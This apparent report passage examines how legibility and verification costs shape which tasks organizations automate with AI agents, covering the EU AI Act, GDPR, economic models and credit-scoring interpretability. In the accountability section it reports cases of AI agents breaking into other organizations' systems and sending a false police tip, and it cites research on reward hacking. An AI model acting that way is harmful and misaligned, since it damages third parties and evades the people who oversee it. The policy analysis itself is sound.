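A points-based score would provide the same answer at almost no cost, so the more capable system does cost more to explain, as the architecture effect requires. But a cost of €22,000 is unlikely to determine which system a large lender uses. The method also carries a legal risk, because repeated runs show how the agent tends to decide, and a court might want to know what it did when it refused her.

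Companies can also avoid the GDPR's restrictions on fully automated decisions by having a person decide, but that person must do more than sign off on the system's output. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

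### Logs and human control under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties to keep records and allow intervention. It divides them between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. The main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those meant for uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness.

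| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically records events throughout its life |
| 13 | Provider | Make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limits |
| 14 | Provider, with measures for the deployer to carry out | Enable a person to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it and stop it |
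| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers with authority to act, keep logs for at least six months, and tell people that the system is helping to decide about them |
| 86 | Deployer | On request, explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements |

Article 12 sets a fairly loose duty to make a system auditable. The log must capture events that help people spot risks and monitor the system, but for most uses the Act doesn't list the fields it must contain. The article doesn't expressly require the agent's written reasoning, so a provider could satisfy much of it with a log like the payment agent's in section 1, which shows every action but no reasons.

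Article 14 affects the design more directly. If an agent reads 800 applications and emails rejections overnight, a stop button is little use to a recruiter who arrives the next morning. The provider could make the agent hold its rejections until a recruiter releases them. This adds a fixed checkpoint but doesn't limit how capable the agent can be before or after it. The overseer must be able to interpret the output, but need not be able to follow each step that led to it. Whether overseers use the power to intervene well is an empirical question.

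None of the duties on providers and deployers in Articles 12 to 14 and 26 yet applies to hiring or credit. They were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them with Regulation 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus. The National Law Review reports that the regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, and moved the date for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, also gives the December 2027 date. Other rules did start on December 2, 2026, but they have little to do with whether anyone can follow what an agent does. They are new prohibitions and, for systems placed on the market before August 2 of that year, a duty to mark synthetic content.

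It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The other articles in the table are in the postponed chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is among the remedies, so a rejected applicant might argue that the postponement does not cover it. That argument would probably fail, because the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed chapter. Once it applies, Article 86 will close a gap in the GDPR by covering decisions that a person makes on the basis of the system's output, so a company can't avoid it by having a human make the decision.

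### One agent, two tasks

Suppose a German manufacturer buys a general-purpose agent to read supplier invoices, match them to purchase orders and send them to the right departments. The agent does this well, so the head of personnel asks to use the same agent, with the same model and tools, to read job applications and choose candidates to interview. From December 2027, the company's legal position would be roughly as follows.

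| | Sorting invoices | Screening applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Status under the AI Act | Not a listed use | Listed, and so normally high-risk |
| Logs | Ordinary accounting records | Automatic event logs, kept for at least six months |
| Human control | The company decides | A competent overseer with authority to override and stop the agent |
| Reasons | Whatever the supplier's contract provides | An explanation on request under Article 86, and under the GDPR if no person really decides |
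| Can the company learn whether the agent was right? | Usually, from the purchase order | Seldom, because it never sees rejected applicants at work |

The manufacturer could also take on the provider's duties. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. If the vendor sold the agent to process invoices and the manufacturer uses it to assess applicants, the manufacturer must ensure that the system meets Articles 12 to 14.

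Replacing the agent with a weaker system would do little to reduce these duties, because a small machine-learning model that ranks applicants is also high-risk and would still need logs, an overseer and explanations. The law therefore makes screening more expensive to automate but has little effect on which system the company would choose for it. Suppose these duties cost €70,000 a year for either system, and screening would save €60,000 with the agent and €40,000 with the small model. The company would then use neither for screening, but would keep the agent for invoices if it saved even €10,000 there.

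In borderline cases, a system's design can determine whether these duties apply. The Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so a filter that rejects anyone without a driving licence may not be covered, although the GDPR can still apply. The Act also exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task without materially influencing the decision. An agent that only converts applications into a standard format might be exempt, but one that evaluates applicants' performance or reliability would not be, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. So companies have some reason to use written rules, or to split up the job and give the agent only the clerical parts.

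This example supports a version of the task effect, but for a different reason from the one in section 1. The manufacturer prefers to automate invoices because hiring is on a list, and it would do so even if good hires were easy to recognize. The listed uses in the example are also hard to check, so a survey showing that European companies automate invoices before hiring could not separate the two explanations. A better test would include an unlisted task that is hard to check, such as forecasting demand for a new product, where the result isn't clear for months. It would also include an easily checked part of hiring, such as confirming that an applicant holds a required certificate. If companies automated the forecasts but not the certificate checks, the list would be the more likely cause.

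No general federal law in the United States requires employers to tell rejected applicants why they were rejected, although some states and cities regulate hiring software. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew its 2024 circular on background dossiers and algorithmic scores in employment, along with other documents. If a multinational used the same screening agent in Ohio but not in Bavaria after December 2027, that would be good evidence that the law had changed which tasks the company automates.

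### The argument from accountability

All of these duties depend on what an organization uses a system for, but some legal scholars are concerned about the system itself. In *Suspicious Minds*, an essay for the legal publication Lawfare, Winter and O'Keefe (2026) argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that advances in capability must not make AI harder to scrutinize. The essay opens with incidents from that year in which OpenAI's agents conspired over several days to get into the computers of the AI hosting platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

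To get from such incidents to that conclusion, an argument needs premises something like these:

1. Holding someone accountable for harm requires finding out that it happened, who or what caused it and, for many legal wrongs, why.
2. When an agent causes the harm, most of the evidence on these points comes from what the agent leaves visible, such as its actions and written reasoning.
3. An unmonitorable agent leaves too little visible, or leaves a misleading account.
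4. No other legal tool can make up for the missing evidence.

The fourth premise is the most vulnerable. Courts often assign responsibility without knowing why people acted as they did. For example, an employer generally has to pay for harm that an employee causes through negligence at work. Legislators could likewise make organizations pay for any harm their agents cause. An organization that used an opaque agent would then bear the full cost of that opacity, and could decide whether the extra capability was worth it. ECOA already works a little like this, since a lender that can't explain its system is liable for failing to give reasons.

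Liability works well when the harm is visible and the organization can pay. If an agent sends $50,000 to the wrong supplier, the supplier who is still waiting will complain. But liability does little about harm that nobody notices. Winter reports that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a software service, in May, and that independent researchers had only recently discovered the attack. If victims trace one such harm in twenty, and each does €100,000 of damage, the company responsible would have to pay €2 million each time it was caught for its payments to match the damage on average. Courts rarely award twenty times the damage, and a small company could not pay that much.

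Liability without reasons also fails when the reason for a decision is what makes it wrong. Until July 2026, Regulation B recognized an "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its results for a protected group, whatever the lender intended. The CFPB has removed that test, which makes evidence about how a lender reached its decision more important. An applicant who suspects discrimination under ECOA has to show that the lender treated her differently because of, say, her religion, and that is much harder to prove if nobody can tell what the agent responded to.

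The third premise also doesn't fully justify any rule against opaque systems, because an agent whose reasoning nobody can read may still be monitorable through its actions. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design agents to refuse illegal actions. For many crimes, a record of an agent's actions would be enough to check whether it had refused. The argument is therefore strongest for wrongs that are hidden or depend on motive, and it supports a duty to keep agents monitorable better than a duty to make every step readable.

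Such a duty would still differ from those the AI Act attaches to its listed uses. If it applied to all agents, an organization could not avoid it by moving an opaque agent from screening job applications to processing invoices, and would have to replace or redesign the agent.

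## How the cost of checking decides what is automated

A duty to explain an agent's decisions changes what an organization automates only if complying uses up what the agent saves. Checking the agent's work has often used up much of that saving already. Several models from 2026 describe how organizations might weigh these costs, but they give different results when checking is expensive. Organizations may leave the work to people, or they may hand it to agents and stop checking.

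### Two costs for every task

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) give every task a cost to automate and a cost to verify. A firm automates a task if an agent can do it for less than a person's wage. It can afford to verify the result if checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it would pay to be sure of the result.

The model's formula for the first cost is, in words:

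cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × recorded knowledge)

Recorded knowledge includes public science and a firm's private data. As computing power grows, the cost falls for every task at once. The cost to verify depends on people:

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until an error would show ÷ expert's experience

If a supplier notices a wrong payment within a month, but a bank needs a year to learn whether it treated a struggling borrower correctly, having the same expert verify the bank's decision costs twelve times as much as verifying the payment. Experience helps an expert judge a result before the outcome is known, but experienced people also charge more. If doubling an expert's experience multiplies her wage by 2.8, verification becomes 40% more expensive, even though she works twice as fast.

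This formula probably overstates the cost of slow feedback. A reviewer might read the borrower's file in twenty minutes, and she isn't paid for the rest of the year spent waiting. Catalini and colleagues justify the formula by counting the time during which someone remains liable for an undetected error. The worked example below separates the reviewer's labour from the losses due to errors she misses, which is clearer.

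The two costs divide tasks into four zones. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: matching invoices to orders | Runaway risk zone: judging whether a borrower can recover |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: mending a leaking roof | Pure tacit zone: choosing a chief executive |

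Catalini and colleagues expect the runaway risk zone to grow. Cheaper computing makes more tasks worth automating. Verification may also become more expensive, because people learn to check work by first doing it, and fewer will gain that experience if agents take over entry-level jobs.

In this model, the value of legibility depends on how hard the output is to check. A rule that demands reasons for every step would add expense with little benefit if the output is easy to check, as with a machine-checked proof. For output that is hard to check, a reliable record of what the agent did could lower the cost to verify and bring the task into the safe zone.

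### Deploying agents without checks

Catalini and colleagues predict that firms will use agents for tasks in the runaway risk zone. The firm keeps what it saves on wages, while other people often bear much of the harm from mistakes, so the firm may do best to deploy the agent and not check its work. In the model, a firm sets its verification budget to minimize the sum of what it spends on checking and what it expects to pay for unverified mistakes. If it never has to pay for mistakes, it spends as little on checking as it can.

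Under the task effect, a legibility requirement discourages firms from automating work that is hard to check. In the runaway risk zone, where firms have already automated such work, requiring an audit trail instead makes them take on some of the risk they had left to others. Catalini and colleagues group such requirements with strict liability and compulsory insurance, all of which make firms willing to spend more on verification.

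*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) makes a more cautious prediction. Agents make it cheaper to assemble a service from separate suppliers' components, which should lead more organizations to do so, but this effect weakens as verification costs rise. An organization that has to defend a piece of work can't use it if nobody can cheaply confirm that it meets the required standard. Both works are theoretical, and they may simply describe different organizations, since only those that answer for their mistakes would hold back when checking is expensive.

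Firms could also use AI to check AI. Catalini and colleagues warn that this gives false confidence because the checker may share the agent's blind spots, but they assume the problem is large and do not estimate it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) gives some idea of its size. Ten agents worked on command-line tasks and almost always checked their own answers. On average they caught 61% of their wrong answers and repaired about half of those. Missing about four errors in ten is poor for a final check but useful for one that costs almost nothing. Agents may well catch fewer errors when they assess a borrower's claim, since they can't test that decision by running a program.

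### Doing the work or handing it over

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a single worker who can do a task herself, delegate it to an AI system, or delegate it and check the result. Her expected cost is:

(1 − d)C<sub>w</sub> + d(C<sub>a</sub> + C<sub>v</sub>(s) + (1 − p<sub>a</sub>)φ(s)C<sub>w</sub>)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d | The probability that she delegates the task, from 0 to 1 |
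| s | The effort she puts into checking, from 0 to 1 |
| C<sub>w</sub> | What it costs her to do the task |
| C<sub>a</sub> | What it costs to run the AI |
| C<sub>v</sub>(s) | What it costs her to check with effort s; each extra bit of effort costs more than the last |
| p<sub>a</sub> | The probability that the AI succeeds, so 1 − p<sub>a</sub> is its error rate |
| φ(s) | The share of the AI's errors she catches with effort s; each extra bit of effort catches fewer |

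The final term accounts for her redoing the task whenever she catches an error. She weighs this cost against what she gains if the task succeeds and what she loses if it fails.

For a given level of checking, her costs and her chance of success both change at a constant rate as she delegates more. If delegating a tenth of her tasks is worthwhile, delegating the next tenth is equally worthwhile. She therefore delegates everything or nothing, and a tiny change in costs can switch her between the two.

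In the model's standard example, success is worth 8 to the worker and failure is worth −6. She succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, so delegating without a check lowers her expected payoff from results by (8 + 6) × 0.10 = 1.4. If she checks too poorly for checking to be worthwhile, she does every task herself when her own work costs less than 1.4 a task and delegates every task when it costs more. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, this threshold falls to 0.7. A worker whose own work costs 1.0 a task would then start delegating, and her success rate would fall from 75% to 70%, because the AI is now good enough to be worth delegating to but still worse than she is.

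Real organizations will probably switch less abruptly. Huang and colleagues show that if delegation becomes harder to manage as it grows, the worker may delegate only some of her tasks. Cases also differ in difficulty, so a bank might hand over simple claims this year and harder ones the next.

In the model, the worker's interests also differ from her employer's. She bears the effort of checking, while the employer bears most of the loss from a missed error, so she may check less than the employer would like. If the employer can see how much she checks, it can reward her for checking, which leads to more checking in the model.

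To show how one might fit the model to data, Huang and colleagues use one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The AI got every finding right in 14 cases, the clinician working alone in 17, and the clinician with the AI's output in 15. The clinician worked about a third faster with the AI. In the model's terms, checking took over 60% of the time of an unaided reading but caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. One case more or less would change the 9% figure a lot, but it suggests that even a trained reviewer who can see all the evidence may catch few errors.

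### Measured and unmeasured work

An older result in economics seems to predict the task effect directly. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why workers neglect duties that nobody measures. Suppose a school pays teachers for their students' test scores but also wants them to encourage curiosity, which it cannot measure. A teacher's time is limited, so if only test preparation earns her extra money, she will spend all her time on it. When the unmeasured duty is essential, the school does better to pay a fixed wage, assuming teachers will do some work without a bonus.

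The result depends on a worker who has limited attention and responds to pay, so it does not imply that organizations will automate whatever they can measure. An agent matching invoices for a bank does not become less careful when another copy handles borrowers' claims. And when the bank chooses tasks for its agents, it is in the position of the school rather than the teacher.

The result does apply to the managers who make that choice. If a head of operations gets a bonus for documented savings, she will spend her time automating invoices, where savings show up in the accounts, even if automating claims would be worth more. Her bonus could therefore produce the same pattern as the task effect in an organization that faces no legibility requirement.

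The result may also apply to training. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) extends it to AI systems by treating the system as the party that optimizes whatever its designers evaluate. An agent trained to close claims might become good at closing them but bad at noticing that a borrower has misunderstood her options. It would make more errors on tasks that are hard to measure, and a bank could decline to automate those tasks simply because the agent is unreliable at them.

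Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider how an employer should divide many small tasks between two identical workers. The best division gives one worker the tasks that are easiest to monitor and the other the hardest. This closely resembles a bank giving invoices to an AI agent and claims to its staff, but the resemblance is weak evidence for the task effect. In the model, the division makes sense because workers want compensation for the risk that comes with performance pay based on a noisy measure, whereas an AI agent needs none.

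The theory's account of workplace restrictions applies better to AI agents. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that employers should place the tightest limits on what workers may do when their performance is hard to measure, and they offer this as an explanation for the rigid rules of bureaucracies. By the same logic, a bank would put a claims-handling agent into a fixed workflow with narrow permissions, even if nobody demanded legibility.

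### Invoices and hardship claims

A worked example shows how the two effects can arise together. The figures are invented. A bank wants to automate two tasks: matching suppliers' invoices to its orders, and deciding hardship claims, in which borrowers who have fallen behind ask for easier terms. What it saves on each case is:

saving = H − r − c − k − e(1 − q)L − eqH

H is the cost of having a person do a case, r is the cost of running the agent, c is the cost of checking its work, and k is the cost a legibility requirement adds. The agent makes an error in a share e of cases, and the check catches a share q of those errors. A person redoes each case with a caught error at cost H, and each missed error costs L. Apart from k and the losses from missed errors, these costs make up Huang and colleagues' cost function for a worker who delegates everything.

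For invoices, H is $20, c is $1, q is 0.9 and L is $200. For hardship claims, H is $60, c is $25, q is 0.5 and L is $600. The bank can use an open-ended agent, which errs in 4% of cases and costs $2 to run, or a fixed workflow, which errs in 10% and costs $1.

| Dollars per case | Invoices, open-ended | Invoices, workflow | Claims, open-ended | Claims, workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's cost avoided (H) | 20.00 | 20.00 | 60.00 | 60.00 |
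| Running cost (r) | −2.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 | −1.00 |
| Checking (c) | −1.00 | −1.00 | −25.00 | −25.00 |
| Missed errors, e(1 − q)L | −0.80 | −2.00 | −12.00 | −30.00 |
| Redone cases, eqH | −0.72 | −1.80 | −1.20 | −3.00 |
| **Saving without the requirement** | **15.48** | **14.20** | **19.80** | **1.00** |
| Requirement (k) | −3.00 | −0.50 | −22.00 | −5.00 |
| **Saving with the requirement** | **12.48** | **13.70** | **−2.20** | **−4.00** |

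Without the legibility requirement, the bank uses the open-ended agent for both tasks. The requirement has an architecture effect, in which the bank moves invoices to the workflow even though the workflow makes more than twice as many errors. It also has a task effect, in which the bank returns hardship claims to its staff because neither system now saves money on them.

The requirement might also make checking more effective. If a readable record lets reviewers catch 90% of the open-ended agent's errors on hardship claims instead of 50%, the agent saves $6.44 a claim and the bank can use it again. But the record may also help reviewers of the workflow, which saves more than the agent if they catch more than about 69% of its errors. If they catch 90%, the workflow saves $17.60 a claim, and the bank chooses it even though it is the weaker system.

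All these figures assume that the bank checks every case, which it might not do if it were free to choose. When a check catches an error, the bank pays H to redo the case instead of losing L, so checking is worthwhile only if eq(L − H) is more than the price of a check, c. For the open-ended agent, eq(L − H) is $6.48 on invoices, where a check costs $1, and $10.80 on claims, where a check costs $25. The bank saves $34.00 on each claim if it doesn't check, compared with $19.80 if it does. A requirement to check and keep a record would then lead the bank to replace an unchecked agent with people.

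Whether that is an improvement depends on who bears the loss. If a wrong decision costs $600 in total and the bank pays all of it, unchecked deployment is the cheapest way to handle claims. But if a wrong decision also costs the borrower $900 that the bank never repays, the full loss is $1,500. At that loss, the unchecked agent is $2.00 a claim worse than a person, while the checked agent is $1.80 better. The bank would still use the unchecked agent, as Catalini and colleagues predict, because the bank itself saves $34.00 a claim.

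The bank's best choice depends on its share of the loss. It uses the agent unchecked if a missed error costs it less than $1,310, checks the agent's work between $1,310 and $1,590, and returns claims to its staff above that. The caution in *Redrawing the AI Map* would suit a bank near the top of this range. Checked automation is the best choice only within a narrow band in this example, so making the bank more liable could move it almost directly from using the agent unchecked to not using it at all.

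A cheap automatic check would give the bank more options. If the agent could catch 60% of its own errors on claims for $0.50 a case, the bank would save $46.46 a claim. That catch rate is close to the average in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* However, this check would not satisfy a rule that requires a person to review the file.

The formula also understates what agents save because it assumes that people never make mistakes. If the bank's staff wrongly decide 2% of hardship claims, at the same cost of $600 each, the open-ended agent saves $9.56 a claim even with the requirement and its original 50% detection rate. The task effect in the table would disappear. Predicting what a bank will automate therefore requires knowing how often its staff make mistakes, which many organizations have never measured.

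### When a requirement changes the choice

The example suggests general conditions for each outcome:

- **Architecture effect.** The requirement must add more to the cost of the stronger system than that system's advantage over the weaker one, and the weaker system must still save money. On invoices the stronger system's advantage is $1.28, and the requirement costs $2.50 more for it.
- **Task effect.** The requirement must use up the savings of every available system on one task but not on another. The open-ended agent is still the better system for claims, but it is no longer better than a person.
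- **Wider adoption.** A task that did not pay before must pay with the requirement. If the record raises the share of errors caught by Δq, the gain is eΔq(L − H), and this has to cover both k and the original shortfall.

The example does not meet the condition for wider adoption, because the bank was already willing to automate claims. It would meet the condition if the bank had only the fixed workflow and a missed error cost $650. The workflow would then lose $1.50 a claim without the requirement, but would save $17.10 a claim with it if reviewers caught 90% of the errors.

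But if keeping a record is that profitable, the bank should do it without a requirement. A requirement adds something only if organizations have overlooked the benefit or if part of it goes to others. Catalini and colleagues give a reason to expect that part of it goes to others. Each firm that works on verification produces tools and precedents that other firms can use, so each has an incentive to wait for someone else to pay. A common requirement might create enough demand for good review software to make it cheap for everyone.

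The cost of a requirement also depends on when someone has to check. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes firms that let AI carry out several consecutive steps and have a person verify only the final output. The firm pays for one check however long the chain is, though each added step lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds. Four steps that each succeed 99% of the time give a success rate of 96%, the same as the open-ended agent's. If a rule required a $12 review after each of the four steps, the bank would spend $48 on checking a hardship claim instead of $25. Automation would then lose money unless the extra reviews raised the share of errors caught from 50% to about 65%. A rule that only required the agent to log each step would still let the bank check just the final output.

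Demirer and colleagues find patterns consistent with this in data on occupations and business processes. AI tends to carry out steps in unbroken runs, and it is more likely to do a given type of step in workflows where it also does the neighbouring ones. The data do not show that the cost of checking causes these patterns, but they suggest that a compulsory checkpoint could also affect the steps around it.

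### Fixed costs and the number of cases

Much of the cost of compliance does not depend on how many cases an agent handles. A bank has to document the system, build the logging and train reviewers whether it decides a hundred claims or a million. The costs in the example could arise this way. Suppose the requirement costs $200,000 a year for the open-ended agent on each task, plus $1 for each invoice or $2 for each claim. With 100,000 invoices and 10,000 claims a year, the total is $3 an invoice and $22 a claim. For the workflow, a fixed cost of $50,000 a year on each task, with no additional cost per case, gives the other two figures, $0.50 an invoice and $5 a claim.

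On these assumptions, a bank with 20,000 hardship claims would save $7.80 on each by using the open-ended agent, and would automate a task that the smaller bank leaves to its staff. The break-even point is about 11,200 claims. The architecture effect also fades with volume. Above about 536,000 invoices a year, the bank would go back to the open-ended agent. A requirement with high fixed costs therefore favours common tasks and large organizations, and it disadvantages the stronger system most when the cost is spread over few cases.

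This makes the task effect easy to misread. Work that calls for judgement is often rare, so an organization may leave it to people because there are few cases, not because it is hard to check. In the example, both the number of cases and the difficulty of checking matter. With 10,000 invoices and 10,000 claims, the bank would still automate only the invoices, using the workflow and saving $9.20 on each. With 20,000 of each, it would automate both. A fair test of the task effect would compare tasks that organizations handle in similar numbers.

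## What is lost when a simple model replaces an opaque one

In the invoice example, a legibility requirement moved the bank to a workflow that made more than twice as many errors as the open-ended agent, but those error rates were only illustrative. If simple systems are about as accurate as complex ones, the architecture effect does little harm, because an organization that picks the simpler system gives up almost no accuracy. Credit scoring is a good place to look for real figures, since researchers have compared simple and opaque models there for decades.

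### What makes a model readable

A scorecard gives an applicant points for each of a few facts and adds them up. The points usually come from logistic regression, which estimates the probability of default, p, like this:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + …

Each x is a fact about the applicant, such as the number of recent late payments, and each b is its weight. Because the formula only adds terms, a fact counts the same for every applicant, whatever else is in the file. With a weight of 0.7, for example, each late payment doubles the odds of default. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), logistic regression had become the industry standard by the 1990s, and nothing has replaced it in regulated consumer lending.

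A small decision tree is readable for a different reason. It consists of a few questions in order, such as whether the applicant missed a payment this year and, if so, whether she uses more than 80% of her credit limit. A reader can follow the applicant's branch from top to bottom.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the subject. For example, a developer can require that predicted risk never falls as missed payments rise. Rudin adds that using few variables often helps with tabular data, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. A scorecard with 200 variables would therefore be hard to understand as a whole, like the fraud engine with 40,000 rules.

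Many opaque credit models use XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it, and adds up their results. For *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a study by the research nonprofit FinRegLab, Zhao and Cochran (2025) built an XGBoost model with 1,414 trees from credit records. Each tree can use several variables, so it is hard to tell how much any one of them contributes (*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, 2025).

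Developers can explain an opaque model's predictions afterwards with a tool such as SHAP, which divides each prediction among the variables. Suppose the average predicted risk of default is 4%. A late payment alone raises it to 7%, a high card balance alone raises it to 6%, and both together raise it to 12%. The late payment adds 3 points if considered first and 6 if considered second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 4.5. The balance adds 2 or 5 points, so it gets 3.5. The two figures account for the whole 8-point rise, but they don't show how the variables combine. An applicant with both who paid off her balance would lower her predicted risk by 5 points, not 3.5.

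### Rudin's case against opaque models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should stop using opaque models with added explanations for high-stakes decisions. The argument has two main premises:

1. An explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful to it. If it were, one could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which one.
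2. When the data are structured and the variables are meaningful, a well-built interpretable model is usually about as accurate as an opaque one.

The best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs, but Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, is equally accurate. The long questionnaire also makes mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

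Simple models can even end up more accurate, because people can learn from them. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by reading its models to find and correct problems in the data.

A lender rarely needs a complete explanation of a model's decision. For an adverse action notice, it needs the principal reasons. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanation tools from seven companies, and some open-source ones, could find the variables behind a refusal. The test was to improve the variables each tool picked out and see whether the predicted risk fell more than it did when randomly chosen variables were improved. It did for some tools, but others were no better than chance. The better tools sometimes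 disagreed about complex models, for example over whether 30-day or 90-day mortgage arrears mattered more, but they mostly agreed once related variables were grouped. A lender can therefore get usable reasons from an opaque model, but only if it tests the tool first.

Simple models also conceal some choices. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) gives the example of a developer who has four similar measures of an applicant's credit limits and keeps two. The developer usually documents what went into the model but not why the other two were left out.

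### How large the gap is in lending

The second premise is easier to test. Researchers usually measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* takes its baseline from Lessmann and colleagues' 2015 benchmark of 41 methods, in which models that combine many predictors beat logistic regression by 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC.

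Zhao and Cochran found a smaller gap with better data. They used records of 424,546 Americans who opened a credit account between April 2018 and March 2019, and counted serious delinquencies and other defaults over the next twelve months. They built the logistic regression much as a bank would, with separate scorecards for five groups of borrowers, and tested both models on accounts they had not used to build them.

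| | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.865 | 0.883 |
| Share approved if the lender accepts predicted risks up to 3% | 65.2% | 67.7% |

Out of a million applicants, XGBoost would approve about 25,000 more people, and the share of eventual defaulters it approved would be at least 9% lower. A lender that accepted predicted risks up to 7% would approve about as many people as before, or slightly fewer, but would avoid even more defaulters.

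The gap may be larger than a bank would see in practice. Zhao and Cochran did not limit the XGBoost model to make it explainable, and they tested it on accounts from the same year as those used to build it, which may overstate how well a flexible model performs. JPMorgan Chase and Capital One funded the study, and both might benefit if regulators became more comfortable with such models.

The gap also depends on the inputs. When Zhao and Cochran replaced the detailed credit records with a standard credit score and added bank account data, XGBoost's lead over logistic regression fell from 0.018 to 0.002. XGBoost got worse, probably because the score leaves out details it had been able to use, while the logistic regression barely improved. The smaller gap therefore offers little support for Rudin, who stresses the value of well-made variables.

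A lender can also choose a model between these two extremes. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) presents scores that a person can add up by hand and that came close to XGBoost on many tasks, though the work is not specific to credit. Other researchers keep the logistic regression and add a few effects extracted from decision trees. The loss from requiring a readable model is the gap between the best readable model and the best opaque one, which can't be larger than the gap for ordinary logistic regression and is probably smaller. For lending, Rudin seems right that the loss is small, but it isn't always zero, and a large lender would notice a difference of one or two points.

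### When a regulator should allow complexity

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) considers whether a regulator should ban complex models if she can't fully understand them. In the paper's theory, a lender chooses a function to predict repayment and wants it to be as accurate as possible. The regulator wants something slightly different, such as smaller gaps between ethnic groups or more caution about recessions. She can take in only a simplified description of the function, which consists of the weights in a linear regression of its predictions on a few variables.

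The regulator has two options. She can ban complexity by limiting the lender to a few variables, which gives her control of the whole model. Or she can use an audit, which allows any function as long as the weights in its simplified description match her own. With an audit, she controls the part of the model she can see and the lender chooses the rest.

Suppose the function uses two facts, each true of half the applicants and unrelated to the other. The lender and the regulator agree that a past default should lower the predicted chance of repayment by 10 points and a clean record should raise it by 10. They disagree about home-equity credit lines. The lender would add 5 points for having one and subtract 5 for not having one. The regulator fears that borrowers with these credit lines will default in a recession, so she would subtract 3 points for having one and add 3 for not having one.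 She can take in only one of the two weights.

| Policy | Distance from the regulator's ideal | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ban: the model uses only past default | 3 points | 9 |
| Audit of the weight on past default | 8 points | 64 |
| Audit of the weight on credit lines | 0 points | 0 |

An audit of past default is worse than a ban because it checks something the two already agree on. An audit of credit lines is better than both. If the two disagreed less, so that the lender wanted to subtract 1 point for having a credit line and add 1 for not having one, even the audit of past default would beat the ban, with a squared error of 4.

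The general result has the same form. Let f<sub>L</sub> be the lender's preferred predictions, f<sub>R</sub> the regulator's, and s and t the best simple descriptions of the expressions they are subtracted from. Allowing complexity is better for the regulator if and only if:

average of (f<sub>L</sub> − f<sub>R</sub> − s)² < average of (f<sub>R</sub> − t)²

A ban is inefficient when the disagreement is easier to describe simply than the regulator's ideal model. The best audit therefore uses the variables that best describe the disagreement. Many explanation tools instead select the variables that account for most of the model's behaviour, which in the example would be past default.

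A ban can also create a conflict where none existed. If the lender and the regulator agree about every applicant's risk but care about different groups of applicants, a flexible model can suit both of them. A simple model has to misjudge some applicants, and the lender and the regulator will disagree about which ones it should misjudge.

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess tested the theory on about 300,000 credit files. The complex model used XGBoost with 518 variables, and the simple one was a linear regression with five. In one test, the regulator wanted similar predictions for minority and other applicants.

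| Model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Gap in average predicted repayment (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.6 | 10.1 | 0.093 |
| Complex, general audit | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted audit | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.103 |
| Simple, lender sets the weights | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.110 |
| Simple, regulator sets the weights | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.114 |

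The targeted audit nearly eliminated the gap in approvals and still left the complex model more accurate than either simple one. But the lender lost more than half of the accuracy it had gained from complexity.

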